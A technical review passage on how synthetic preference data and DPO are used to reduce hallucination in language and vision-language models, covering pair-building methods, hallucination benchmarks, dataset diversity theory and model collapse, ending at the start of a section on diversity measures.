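# Quality and diversity of synthetic preference data for reducing hallucination as datasets grow

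## How synthetic preference data are used to reduce hallucination

Large language models and vision-language models, which also take images as input, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or that the given image or document doesn't support. Researchers call this hallucination. A common way to reduce it is to train a finished model further on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better grounded than the other, so that the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely.

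People can write and label such pairs, but this is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have one machine-written biography checked against Wikipedia. Developers therefore use other models to write the prompts, answers or labels, which produces synthetic preference data. The comparison datasets listed in *Synth-Align* (Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung, 2024) range from 1,400 pairs with human feedback to 750,000 pairs ranked by CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. However, *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that synthetic training answers may themselves contain hallucinations, or may teach a model to answer questions when it does not know the answer.

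### What counts as a hallucination

For text models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the prompt or a document in it. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which a document places the Eiffel Tower in Paris but the model's summary places it in Rome. A summary that says Paris has a rainforest, which the document never mentioned, is also a hallucination. Some researchers use a narrower definition that covers only conflicts with the evidence the model was supposed to use. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the definition affects what a benchmark measures.

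For vision-language models, the evidence is the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a captioning model describes a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", although the photograph contains no bench. Besides inventing objects, a model can get an attribute wrong, such as a colour or a number, or a relation between two objects.

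### The preference pair and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. For example, a photograph might show a brown dog asleep on a blue sofa, in a room with a lamp and a rug. The prompt is "Describe this image." The preferred answer is "A brown dog is asleep on a blue sofa beside a lamp." The rejected answer is "A brown dog is asleep on a blue sofa beside a cat."

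Most of the work on hallucination trains on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the preferences and then trained the language model to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model and minimises one loss:

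$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w)-\log \rho(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any image, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The dataset of pairs is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training, so the fraction $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ has become since the start. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference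 model.

At the start of training, the policy and the reference are identical, so $\rho(y_w)$ and $\rho(y_l)$ both equal 1 and the loss on any pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. If some training makes the lamp sentence twice as likely and the cat sentence half as likely, the loss on this pair drops to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting.

Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The push is large when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order relative to the reference, and it shrinks as the right order becomes clearer. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' policy-to-reference probability ratios, it can also fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability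 falls faster.

The formula does not check whether the preferred answer is true. If the labels were swapped, the same step would teach the model to report the cat. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler version of this problem in long answers. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences, so training pushes up a false sentence in a preferred answer as strongly as the true ones around it, and pushes down a true sentence in a rejected answer.

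Even when the preference label is correct, the policy may learn to prefer the right answer without using the evidence that makes it right. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park et al., 2026) measured how much a model's preference for the better answer weakens when a helpful caption is removed from the input. The change clustered near zero for DPO and two of its variants. The paper's training experiments use LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open vision-language model from 2023, and the smaller Qwen2-VL-2B. The result suggests that a model can fit many preference pairs from the wording alone, but it does not prove that these models ignore the image, because the test removed only the caption.

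### Four ways of making pairs

The methods differ mainly in where the two answers in each preference pair come from. It matters whether the answers are on-policy, meaning that the model being trained wrote them or would write something similar. Answers from another model are usually off-policy.

The most direct method is to insert errors into correct answers. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, sampled 17,000 examples from LLaVA's training data, kept the existing answers as the preferred ones, and had GPT-4V write a faulty version of each. For image descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear alongside the real ones, or changed the objects' attributes or the relations between them. In one example, it added fishing poles to a description of two men in a small boat.

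This method requires roughly one call to a strong model per pair and a supply of answers that are already correct. Its main weakness is that the supplied answers may contain errors. Liu and colleagues describe how text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training answers from captions, without access to the images. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, warn that such answers may contain details that the image does not support. When these details appear in the preferred answer, DPO makes the model more likely to produce them. The errors that GPT-4V inserts are also meant to be plausible, but they may not match the mistakes the policy makes. Zhou and colleagues partly address this mismatch with a second batch of rejected text, which LLaVA-1.5-7B produces during training from a noisy copy of the image.

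A variant uses two similar images. In *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), GPT-5 writes a question about the difference between them and two short answers, each true of only one image. The rejected answer correctly describes the other image, so the wording contains fewer clues about which answer is wrong.

One way to build preference pairs is to correct the policy's own faulty answers. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) have LLaVA-1.5 describe a photograph and break the description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check whether each object is present, and if they disagree, two larger vision-language models check again. Those two models also check the attributes and relations. LLaVA-1.5 then rewrites its answer and adds missing detail, and the result goes through the checks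 again, up to three times for the 7B model and five for the 13B. The researchers discard pairs that still fail, which leaves 5,200 pairs for the 7B model.

That takes a lot of computation per pair, and pairs from difficult images are probably discarded most often, which would tilt the dataset towards easy ones. Errors that both checkers miss stay in the preferred answer. Many earlier projects used GPT-4V to correct the answers instead. This is simpler, but the corrected answer differs from the original in style as well as accuracy, and the policy has to learn both differences at once.

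Gu and colleagues build preference pairs by sampling several answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open text model, and ranking them. A hallucination detector, ANAH-v2, marks each sentence as correct or not. The answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one. Both answers are on-policy, and no one has to supply a correct answer beforehand. However, the method requires generating several answers per question and running the detector on all of them.

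"Preferred" now means only "better than the other samples". Zhou and colleagues object that both answers may be wrong and that any systematic error by the judge ends up in the labels. Gu and colleagues drop a pair if its preferred answer contains nothing correct or its rejected answer contains nothing false. Questions that the policy always gets wrong therefore contribute no pairs, though these are arguably the ones where it most needs improvement.

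Wijaya and colleagues use generated images instead of photographs. GPT-4 writes scene descriptions on ten topics, Stable Diffusion generates four images for each description, and a reward model trained on human ratings selects the best one. GPT-4o turns the scene description into a question, several open vision-language models answer it, and another reward model scores the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the preference pair. This method lets developers control what the images contain, but requires running an image generator, two reward models and several answering models.

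Some of the generated images don't match their prompts. One shows an elderly couple standing in the water instead of feeding ducks, though the reward model detected that error. Wijaya and colleagues also list noisy answers, inherited bias and reduced diversity as dangers of relying on synthetic data. The ranking is another problem because the answer score, as they write it, depends on the answer and has no term for the image. They describe the rejected answers shown in the paper as redundant, speculative or unclear. Such pairs may teach a model to be concise without teaching it much about using the image.

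Nam and Jeong (2026) combine these methods in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*. They have LLaVA-1.5 caption a photograph several times, then generate a new image from each caption. A 72-billion-parameter judge model identifies which objects recur across the generated images and the original. LLaVA-1.5 then writes new answers with those objects as a hint, and the judge picks the best-grounded and worst-grounded answers as a preference pair. The generated images are used only to build the pairs, and training uses the original photograph.

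### Pair quality, diversity and coverage

Three properties of a dataset matter for everything that follows. Pair quality is how far the preferred answer is truly better grounded, and how far the two answers differ in grounding and not merely in style. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another. Coverage is how much of the intended range of topics, tasks and error types the dataset contains. A dataset can do well on two of these and fail on the third, as some invented cases show:

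- A thousand pairs come from a thousand very different photographs, but the judge likes long answers, and in 300 pairs the longer answer is the one with the invented object. The set is diverse, and its pair quality is poor.
- A thousand pairs all have correct labels, and every one shows a dog on a sofa with a cat added to the rejected answer. Pair quality is high, but after the first few dozen pairs there is little left to learn.
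- A thousand pairs have correct labels and range over kitchens, streets, farms and hospitals. Every rejected answer contains an added object, and none gets a colour, a number or a position wrong. Pair quality and diversity are both high, yet coverage has a hole in it.

The last case is close to real practice. Lim and colleagues criticize existing datasets for focusing heavily on invented objects and neglecting attributes and relations. Finding such a gap requires first writing down the range the dataset is meant to cover, because comparing examples with one another will not reveal it.

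Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) review synthetic data in general in *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, and treat coverage as part of diversity. They find that quality mainly helps a model on tasks like those in its training data, while diversity mainly helps on unfamiliar ones. They also find that improving one often reduces the other, and that most generation methods are designed to put quality first.

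### The scores

CHAIR, from Rohrbach and colleagues, is the oldest and most common score for image descriptions. A program picks out the objects that a description mentions, from a list of 80 common types, and compares them with the objects known to be in the image. There are two versions, and lower is better for both:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}\qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{descriptions with an absent object}}{\text{all descriptions}}$$

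The caption with the woman on the bench mentions three objects, one of which is not in the image, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_I$ is 0.33 and its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ is 1.

CHAIR is sensitive to the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the original LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same images, the average answer grew from 64 to 91 words, and $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Test conditions still differ between papers, and so do the results for the same model. Before preference training, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of 66.8% in Zhou and colleagues' comparison and 51.4% in Lim and colleagues'. Figures are therefore safe to compare only if they come from the same paper and were measured under the same conditions.

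A model can also improve its CHAIR score by saying less. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, built a benchmark that makes this visible. It has 1,004 images with detailed annotations, and alongside CHAIR it reports Cover, the share of the annotated objects that a description mentions. For the invented photograph, with its dog, sofa, lamp and rug, the two scores come out as follows:

| Description | CHAIR (lower is better) | Cover (higher is better) |
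|---|---|---|
| A brown dog is asleep on a blue sofa beside a lamp. | 0% | 75% |
| A brown dog is asleep on a blue sofa beside a cat. | 33% | 50% |
| A dog. | 0% | 25% |

The answer "A dog." scores as well as the full description on CHAIR alone. AMBER also reports Hal, the share of answers with any invented object, and Cog, which counts objects that annotators had marked as likely to be imagined. A separate part of AMBER consists of yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

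The effect appears in real training runs. Lim and colleagues' method cut the $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 51.4% to 12.2%, but AMBER Cover fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, so some of the improvement probably comes from mentioning fewer things. Coverage does not have to fall. In the same comparison, oDPO has a Cover of 53.4%, though its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_S$ is much higher, at 34.3%. Whether a shorter, safer description is worse depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which many visually impaired users valued correctness over completeness.

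Short answers have no such advantage on POPE, the benchmark that Li and colleagues proposed in response to CHAIR's instability. The model must say whether a given object is in the image, and for half the questions the right answer is no. The absent objects are chosen at random, from those common across the dataset, or from those that often appear with objects in the image. This last setting, called "adversarial", targets the associations that models tend to hallucinate. A model that always says yes gets half the questions right, and in 2023 some models did little better. POPE does not test attributes, relations or free description.

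For long answers, the equivalent scores are the share of correct sentences, which Gu and colleagues use, and FActScore, which splits an answer into single facts and reports the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. Min and colleagues state that FActScore measures precision and ignores recall, so a model can raise it by giving fewer facts or declining to answer. After training by Gu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 30.3% to 39.4% on biographies, a subject absent from its preference data. The average number of false facts per biography fell by about half, from 31.6 to 15.2, and the number of correct ones fell by more than a quarter, from 16.8 to 12.2.

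The measured improvement also depends on the judge. On questions of the same kind as the training data, the share of sentences judged correct by ANAH-v2, which was also used to select the preference pairs, rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. On the same questions, the score from FActScore, which was not used to build the data, rose from 19.4% to 25.6%.

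## Theory: why each added example brings less that is new

Developers usually get more preference pairs by running the same source for longer, with the same models and prompt templates and often the same kinds of image. Such a source produces some subjects far more often than others, so as the dataset grows, a rising share of the new pairs repeats subjects already in it. The rate of repetition follows from elementary probability.

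### Counting distinct topics

Suppose that each pair belongs to one topic, and that the generator produces topic $i$ with probability $p_i$, whatever it produced before. A topic can be a subject, such as farm animals, or a type of error, such as a wrong colour. One pair misses topic $i$ with probability $1-p_i$, and $n$ pairs all miss it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$. The topic therefore appears at least once with probability $1-(1-p_i)^n$, and adding this up over all topics gives the expected number of distinct topics, $K_n$:

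$$\mathbb{E}[K_n]=\sum_i \Big(1-(1-p_i)^n\Big)$$

The same formula appears in ecology, where the topics are species, and in studies of an author's vocabulary. Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman (2007), in *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, collect its properties. The expected gain from one more pair is

$$\mathbb{E}[K_{n+1}]-\mathbb{E}[K_n]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

because the next pair falls on topic $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the topic is new only if all $n$ earlier pairs missed it. Every term shrinks as $n$ grows, so the gain per pair can only fall. The terms for common topics start large and shrink fastest. When a few topics dominate, the dataset soon contains all of them, and from then on most pairs land on topics it already has.

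An invented example shows the size of the effect. A generator covers 1,000 topics, splitting 90% of its output equally among 100 common topics and the other 10% among 900 rare ones. The last column gives the result for a generator that covers all 1,000 topics equally often.

| Pairs | Distinct topics | Distinct topics if all were equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 195 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 704 | 1,000 |
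| 20,000 | 902 | 1,000 |

Over the first 1,000 pairs, a new topic appears about once every 5 pairs. Over the last 10,000, one appears about once every 50. By the end, each common topic has about 180 pairs, the average rare topic has about two, and 98 topics have none. These figures are averages, but results vary little by chance. A bound from Gnedin and colleagues implies that, at 10,000 pairs, the standard deviation of the number of topics covered is below about 14.

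The calculation is about the dataset, not the training, so it applies unchanged to a single round of preference training. It assumes a fixed generator and independent draws. Developers can deliberately break these assumptions by changing the prompts, showing the generator what it has already written, or working through a varied collection of photographs without repeats. When they simply ask the generator for more examples, the prediction looks roughly right. *Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic and colleagues, 2026) found that the diversity of most general-purpose models' output stagnates or falls between 2,000 and 20,000 samples.

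The formula also counts a topic as covered after one pair, so a second pair on that topic adds nothing to the total. This is a simplification, because one pair about tractors probably teaches a model little about tractors, and a second pair about dogs may contain a new kind of error.

### Adding a filter

So far every pair has counted, right or wrong. Call a pair sound if its preferred answer is truly better grounded than the rejected one, and faulty otherwise. In the invented example, suppose that 80% of pairs on common topics are sound, but only half of those on rare topics, because the generator knows less about them. The developer adds a judge to filter the pairs, and the judge too is weaker on rare topics:

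- On common topics it passes 95% of sound pairs and 20% of faulty ones. Of every 100 pairs, it keeps 76 sound and 4 faulty, so 5% of the kept pairs are faulty.
- On rare topics it passes 30% of sound pairs and 10% of faulty ones. Of every 100 pairs, it keeps 15 sound and 5 faulty, so 25% of the kept pairs are faulty.

The judge keeps 80% of the common pairs and 20% of the rare ones, which cuts the rare topics' share of the dataset from 10% to 2.7%. The developer has to generate about 13,500 pairs to end up with 10,000, and filtering reduces the number of topics they cover from about 800 to 333.

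The filter lowers the usual summary figure, the share of faulty pairs in the whole dataset, from 23% to 5.5%. That figure mostly reflects the common topics. The next table compares this filter with three alternatives, each keeping 10,000 pairs.

| Filter | Distinct topics | Rare topics' share of pairs | Faulty pairs on common topics | Faulty pairs on rare topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 704 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
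| Judge weaker on rare topics | 333 | 2.7% | 5% | 25% |
| Judge equally good on all topics | 604 | 7.4% | 5% | 17% |
| Filter common topics only | 768 | 12% | 5% | 50% |

Filtering with a judge that is equally accurate on every topic would still lose some breadth, because a larger share of the pairs on rare topics are faulty. Most of the loss, though, comes from the judge's weakness on rare topics, where it rejects 70% of the sound pairs. The developer can keep the breadth by exempting rare topics from the filter, but then half the pairs on those topics are faulty. A judge that is more accurate on rare topics would reduce this trade-off between breadth and correctness.

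The developer could also set a quota, generating and filtering pairs until rare topics again make up 10% of those kept. This would restore the 704 topics, but 25% of the rare pairs would still be faulty, and the developer would have to generate about 50,000 pairs instead of 13,500. A quota also requires knowing in advance which topics are rare. Real filters may be better or worse than this one.

### Why preference-tuned generators favour typical answers

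The probabilities $p_i$ have so far been arbitrary. In practice, the generator is usually a model that has gone through preference training, which appears to make its output more uneven.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to think it more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They write the reward that raters give to answer $y$ as

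$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)+\epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is and $\epsilon$ is noise. The probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ comes from a base model, one that has had no preference training, and measures how typical the text is. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful answers.

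To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs from HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, in which both answers to a prompt had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. But equally correct answers can differ in usefulness, and if typical answers are also clearer, part of $\alpha$ reflects real quality.

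The effect on a trained model follows from the objective that DPO shares with earlier methods, which is to maximise reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the starting model. With the biased reward, and the base model as the starting point, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;\cdot\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Among equally useful answers, only the second factor matters, and any positive $\alpha$ makes its exponent larger than 1. With an exponent of 2, chosen only for illustration, an answer that was four times as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. If the invented generator went through such training, with each topic standing for one equally good answer, the share of rare topics would fall from 10% to about 0.14%, and 10,000 pairs would contain about 114 topics instead of 704.

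Zhang and colleagues present typicality bias as one of several causes. The others, drawn from work they cite, are reward models that average over different people's tastes, optimisation that amplifies majority answers, and the supervised fine-tuning and rigid chat templates that come before preference training. They argue that even a perfect reward model and optimiser would leave the typicality bias in the data. The separate question that matters for synthetic preference data is whether a model acting as judge favours typical text as human raters do.

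Other evidence suggests that the narrowing happens at the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all of a model's sampled answers meant the same thing on 40% to 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark.

This may be harmless for a factual question, which often has only one right answer. But it causes problems for methods that build a pair by sampling several answers and ranking them, because the judge has no basis for ranking samples that all mean the same thing. It does more harm when the generator also picks the subjects of the questions or the errors to insert, because the ones it generates most often then fill the dataset.

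Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask for five answers at once, each with its probability. This raised diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than asking for all the answers in one request without probabilities. Both methods change only the prompt, so a developer can try them without retraining the generator.

### Model collapse and the value of real data

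A narrow dataset affects the model trained on it, and that model may then generate the next dataset. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) drew wide attention to this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguish early collapse, in which the model loses rare events, from late collapse, in which its output shrinks to a narrow range that no longer resembles the original data.

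*Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict, and argues that the popular account of the danger is oversimplified. Much of the apparent disagreement between theorems comes from different definitions and different assumptions about what happens to the old data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, define collapse as error that keeps growing from round to round. They study linear regression, where the mathematics is exact. The first model learns from $T$ real examples with $d$ input features and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next model, and so on. After $n$ fits the test error is

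$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}$$

The left formula, from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues, applies when each synthetic dataset replaces the previous data, and the right one applies when the real data and all the synthetic data stay in the training set. In the second case, round $i$ supplies a fraction $1/i$ of the data, so its noise adds only $1/i^2$ to the squared error. The sum of these terms never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64. After ten fits, the error is 10 times its original level with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

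A single round of training on generated data corresponds to $n=2$. The error doubles if the developer discards the real data and rises by a quarter if they keep it, but with only one round it does not keep growing. The theorem's assumptions also fit preference training poorly, because preference training starts from a model that has already learned from a great deal of human text, and it compares answers instead of fitting numbers. The theorem also assumes no filtering, so a synthetic label can only add noise.

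Bounded error does not guarantee diversity either. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on children's stories, and accumulation kept the error from rising. When they trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

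The source of the generated data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proves, for a range of settings, that a model trained only on synthetic data does not collapse if the data come from stable sources. A frozen generator used once is presumably such a source. Collapse becomes a risk again when each trained policy generates the next set of preference pairs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that this loop can also arise when a model first trained on real data is repeatedly fine-tuned.

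### A limit that applies in a single round

*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the theory closest to the counting example, and it does not require a loop. It assumes that real data contain skills, or topics, whose frequency follows a power law, with the $i$-th most common topic appearing in proportion to $i^{-\beta}$. (This $\beta$, which must exceed 1, is not the $\beta$ in DPO.) The generator produces only the $k$ most common topics. The learner answers correctly on every topic that appears at least once in its training data and fails on the rest.

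Trained on $T$ generated examples and tested on real data, this learner has an error that scales as

$$E\;\asymp\;T^{-(\beta-1)/\beta}+k^{-(\beta-1)}$$

The first term falls as the dataset grows, but the second does not depend on $T$. Once $T$ passes about $k^{\beta}$, generating more examples brings almost no improvement. With $\beta=1.5$ and $k=1{,}000$, that happens at roughly 32,000 examples, ignoring constant factors. The missing topics still make up about 2.4% of real cases at that point.

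Two things can cut off the tail of rare topics. Developers often restrict sampling to more likely words, which directly removes rare output. A generator trained on $T_0$ examples will also have missed most topics beyond a rank of about $T_0^{1/\beta}$. By the same reasoning, with $\beta=1.5$, ten times as much data reaches only about 4.6 times as many topics.

According to the theorems, real data can remove the limit only under certain conditions. If the developer collects real examples only from the tail, those examples have to begin almost exactly where the generator stops. If they begin much further out, they leave a gap and the plateau remains. If the developer mixes in a fraction $\pi$ of ordinary real data, the error starts to fall again after about $k^{\beta}/\pi$ examples. With 2% real data in the example above, that takes around 1.6 million examples, far more than the preference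 datasets used to reduce hallucination contain. Dohmatob and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on its own continuations of Wikipedia text, using about 2.2 million sequences, and found that a 2% share of original text substantially reduced the damage.

When real examples are scarce, adding synthetic ones still lowers the error until it plateaus, when most of the remaining error comes from rare cases missing from the synthetic data. This may be why small synthetic datasets so often help.

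For one round of preference training, the assumption of a missing tail seems reasonable, but the assumption about the learner seems too pessimistic. A vision-language model that learns not to invent cats may also invent fewer parrots, which would soften the plateau. However, the theorem also assumes that every generated label is correct. *Context Collapse* cites a much more pessimistic result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. The two results are easier to reconcile if narrow data and wrong data do different kinds of damage. Dohmatob and colleagues themselves note that when answers are probabilistic and the synthetic distribution differs from the real one, training on a mixture of the two leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

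### What verification can and cannot repair

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, examine wrong labels directly. Their theorem concerns a classifier that learns from examples with two possible labels. A generator mislabels a fraction $p$ of them, and a filter passes correct labels at rate $\phi$ and wrong ones at rate $\psi$. With unlimited data, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate if

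$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and perfectly wrong if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The condition just means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering. The filter can be quite poor, provided it passes correct labels more often than wrong ones.

This theorem covers a single round and labels with two possible values, which matches preference labels, but its other assumptions fit less well. For the invented filter, the breaking point is 83% faulty pairs on common topics and 75% on rare ones. The actual shares are 20% and 50%, so the theorem would predict success on both. However, the theorem assumes one error rate for all examples and enough data for the errors to cancel out. The invented dataset has only about 270 rare pairs spread over 900 topics, and when a faulty pair is the only one on its topic, no other pair can cancel its error. Feng and colleagues also found that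 a stronger model can be a worse filter, as Llama-3 chose worse training summaries from Llama-2's output than Llama-2 did.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), studies what happens when the verifier that filters synthetic data has a systematic error. In their linear regression model, the verifier accepts data points close enough to its own estimate of the truth, which may be biased. One round of filtering reduces random error but adds some of the verifier's bias. The trained model improves if the reduction outweighs the added bias, which requires a fairly accurate verifier and plenty of synthetic data. Over many rounds, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong, so the early gains level off or reverse.

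The encouraging half of this result is the one relevant to a single round of preference training, though again only by analogy with regression. Yi and colleagues also assume that the number of accepted samples is the same in every direction of the input space, and they compare these directions to topics such as politics and sports. This assumption acts as a quota for each topic, so the theorem cannot show a filter losing rare topics.

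Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 real handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output, filtered by a verifier. They kept the best 10% of images for each digit separately, because the digits that are easy to generate would otherwise have taken over. Image quality came close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. They attribute the remaining gap partly to the verifier, which disproportionately rejected the forms that were harder to generate. They also cite Ferbach and colleagues, who prove that repeatedly selecting output by an external reward drives a model towards the highest-scoring answers and destroys its diversity.

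### What DPO needs its data to cover

The collapse theorems concern models that imitate their training examples. DPO learns from comparisons, which creates a different problem because the loss includes only the answers in the pairs and does not directly constrain any others.

Suppose that the policy can describe the photograph of the dog on the sofa in three ways, which mention a lamp, a cat or a parrot besides the dog. Of these three, only the lamp is in the photograph. The descriptions have probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the only preference pair has the lamp description as preferred and the cat description as rejected. Training could move the probabilities to 30%, 4% and 66%. The ratio of the lamp's probability to the cat's would then be six times as high, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss would fall from 0.693 to about 0.608, even though the model would now mention a parrot most of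 the time.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work out what rules this out. Their condition, global coverage, says that there is a constant $C$ such that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

They assume that the answers in the pairs come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the condition requires that any answer a policy might give has a reasonable chance of appearing in the data. If the condition holds, DPO falls short of the best possible policy by an amount at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the trained policy fits the true rewards on the data. Without the condition, a policy can fit the data well and still be arbitrarily bad.

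Online reinforcement learning, the older approach with a separate reward model, needs less coverage from the preference data. It trains the policy on answers that the policy generates during training, and it computes the penalty for moving away from the reference model on those same answers, so any drift raises the penalty at once. The data therefore has to cover only the answers of policies near the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores stay within fixed limits.

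These results apply to a single round of DPO on a fixed dataset, which is exactly their setting. How much they say about a real dataset is less clear, for several reasons:

- The theory covers answers to prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. It says nothing about a topic that is absent from the prompts.
- The pairs have to come from the reference model. That is true when developers sample both answers from the policy before training, but not when GPT-4V writes one of them.
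- A language model gives every possible text some probability, so a finite $C$ exists, but it is enormous. An answer of 50 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability below one in $10^{15}$, and $C$ must be larger than $10^{15}$. At that size the guarantee is worthless.
- The failure is a worst case. Song and colleagues prove that a bad policy can fit the data, not that DPO will find it.

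A neural network also generalises between similar answers. Song and colleagues give a small example in which the best answer appears in no pair but shares features with answers that do. DPO can then raise the best answer's probability while lowering that of both answers in the pair. So a fall in the probability of preferred answers can be good or bad, depending on whether the probability moves to better descriptions or to parrots, and the pairs alone do not determine which.

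*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that a dataset fixed in advance is unlikely to provide enough coverage for the strongest models. Song and colleagues propose a remedy called HyPO, which keeps the fixed pairs and adds a penalty for drift from the reference model, computed on the policy's own fresh answers, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, HyPO reduced this drift by almost a third and raised the GPT-4-judged win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. It had a negligible effect on truthfulness, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct scoring 45.0% on TruthfulQA after DPO and 45.6% after HyPO.

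The other remedy is iterative DPO, in which the current policy generates new pairs between rounds of training. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes this as turning DPO into an online method. Iterative DPO improves the coverage of answers, since the parrot would soon appear in a pair and a judge could reject it. But it also brings back the loop in which the judge's systematic errors accumulate and rare topics can disappear over successive rounds.

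## Measurements of generated datasets as they grow

Theory predicts that generators repeat themselves, but not how fast. Researchers measure the rate by generating datasets of increasing size and scoring their diversity. The result depends on which metric they use and how many examples they apply it to.

### Four measures of diversity

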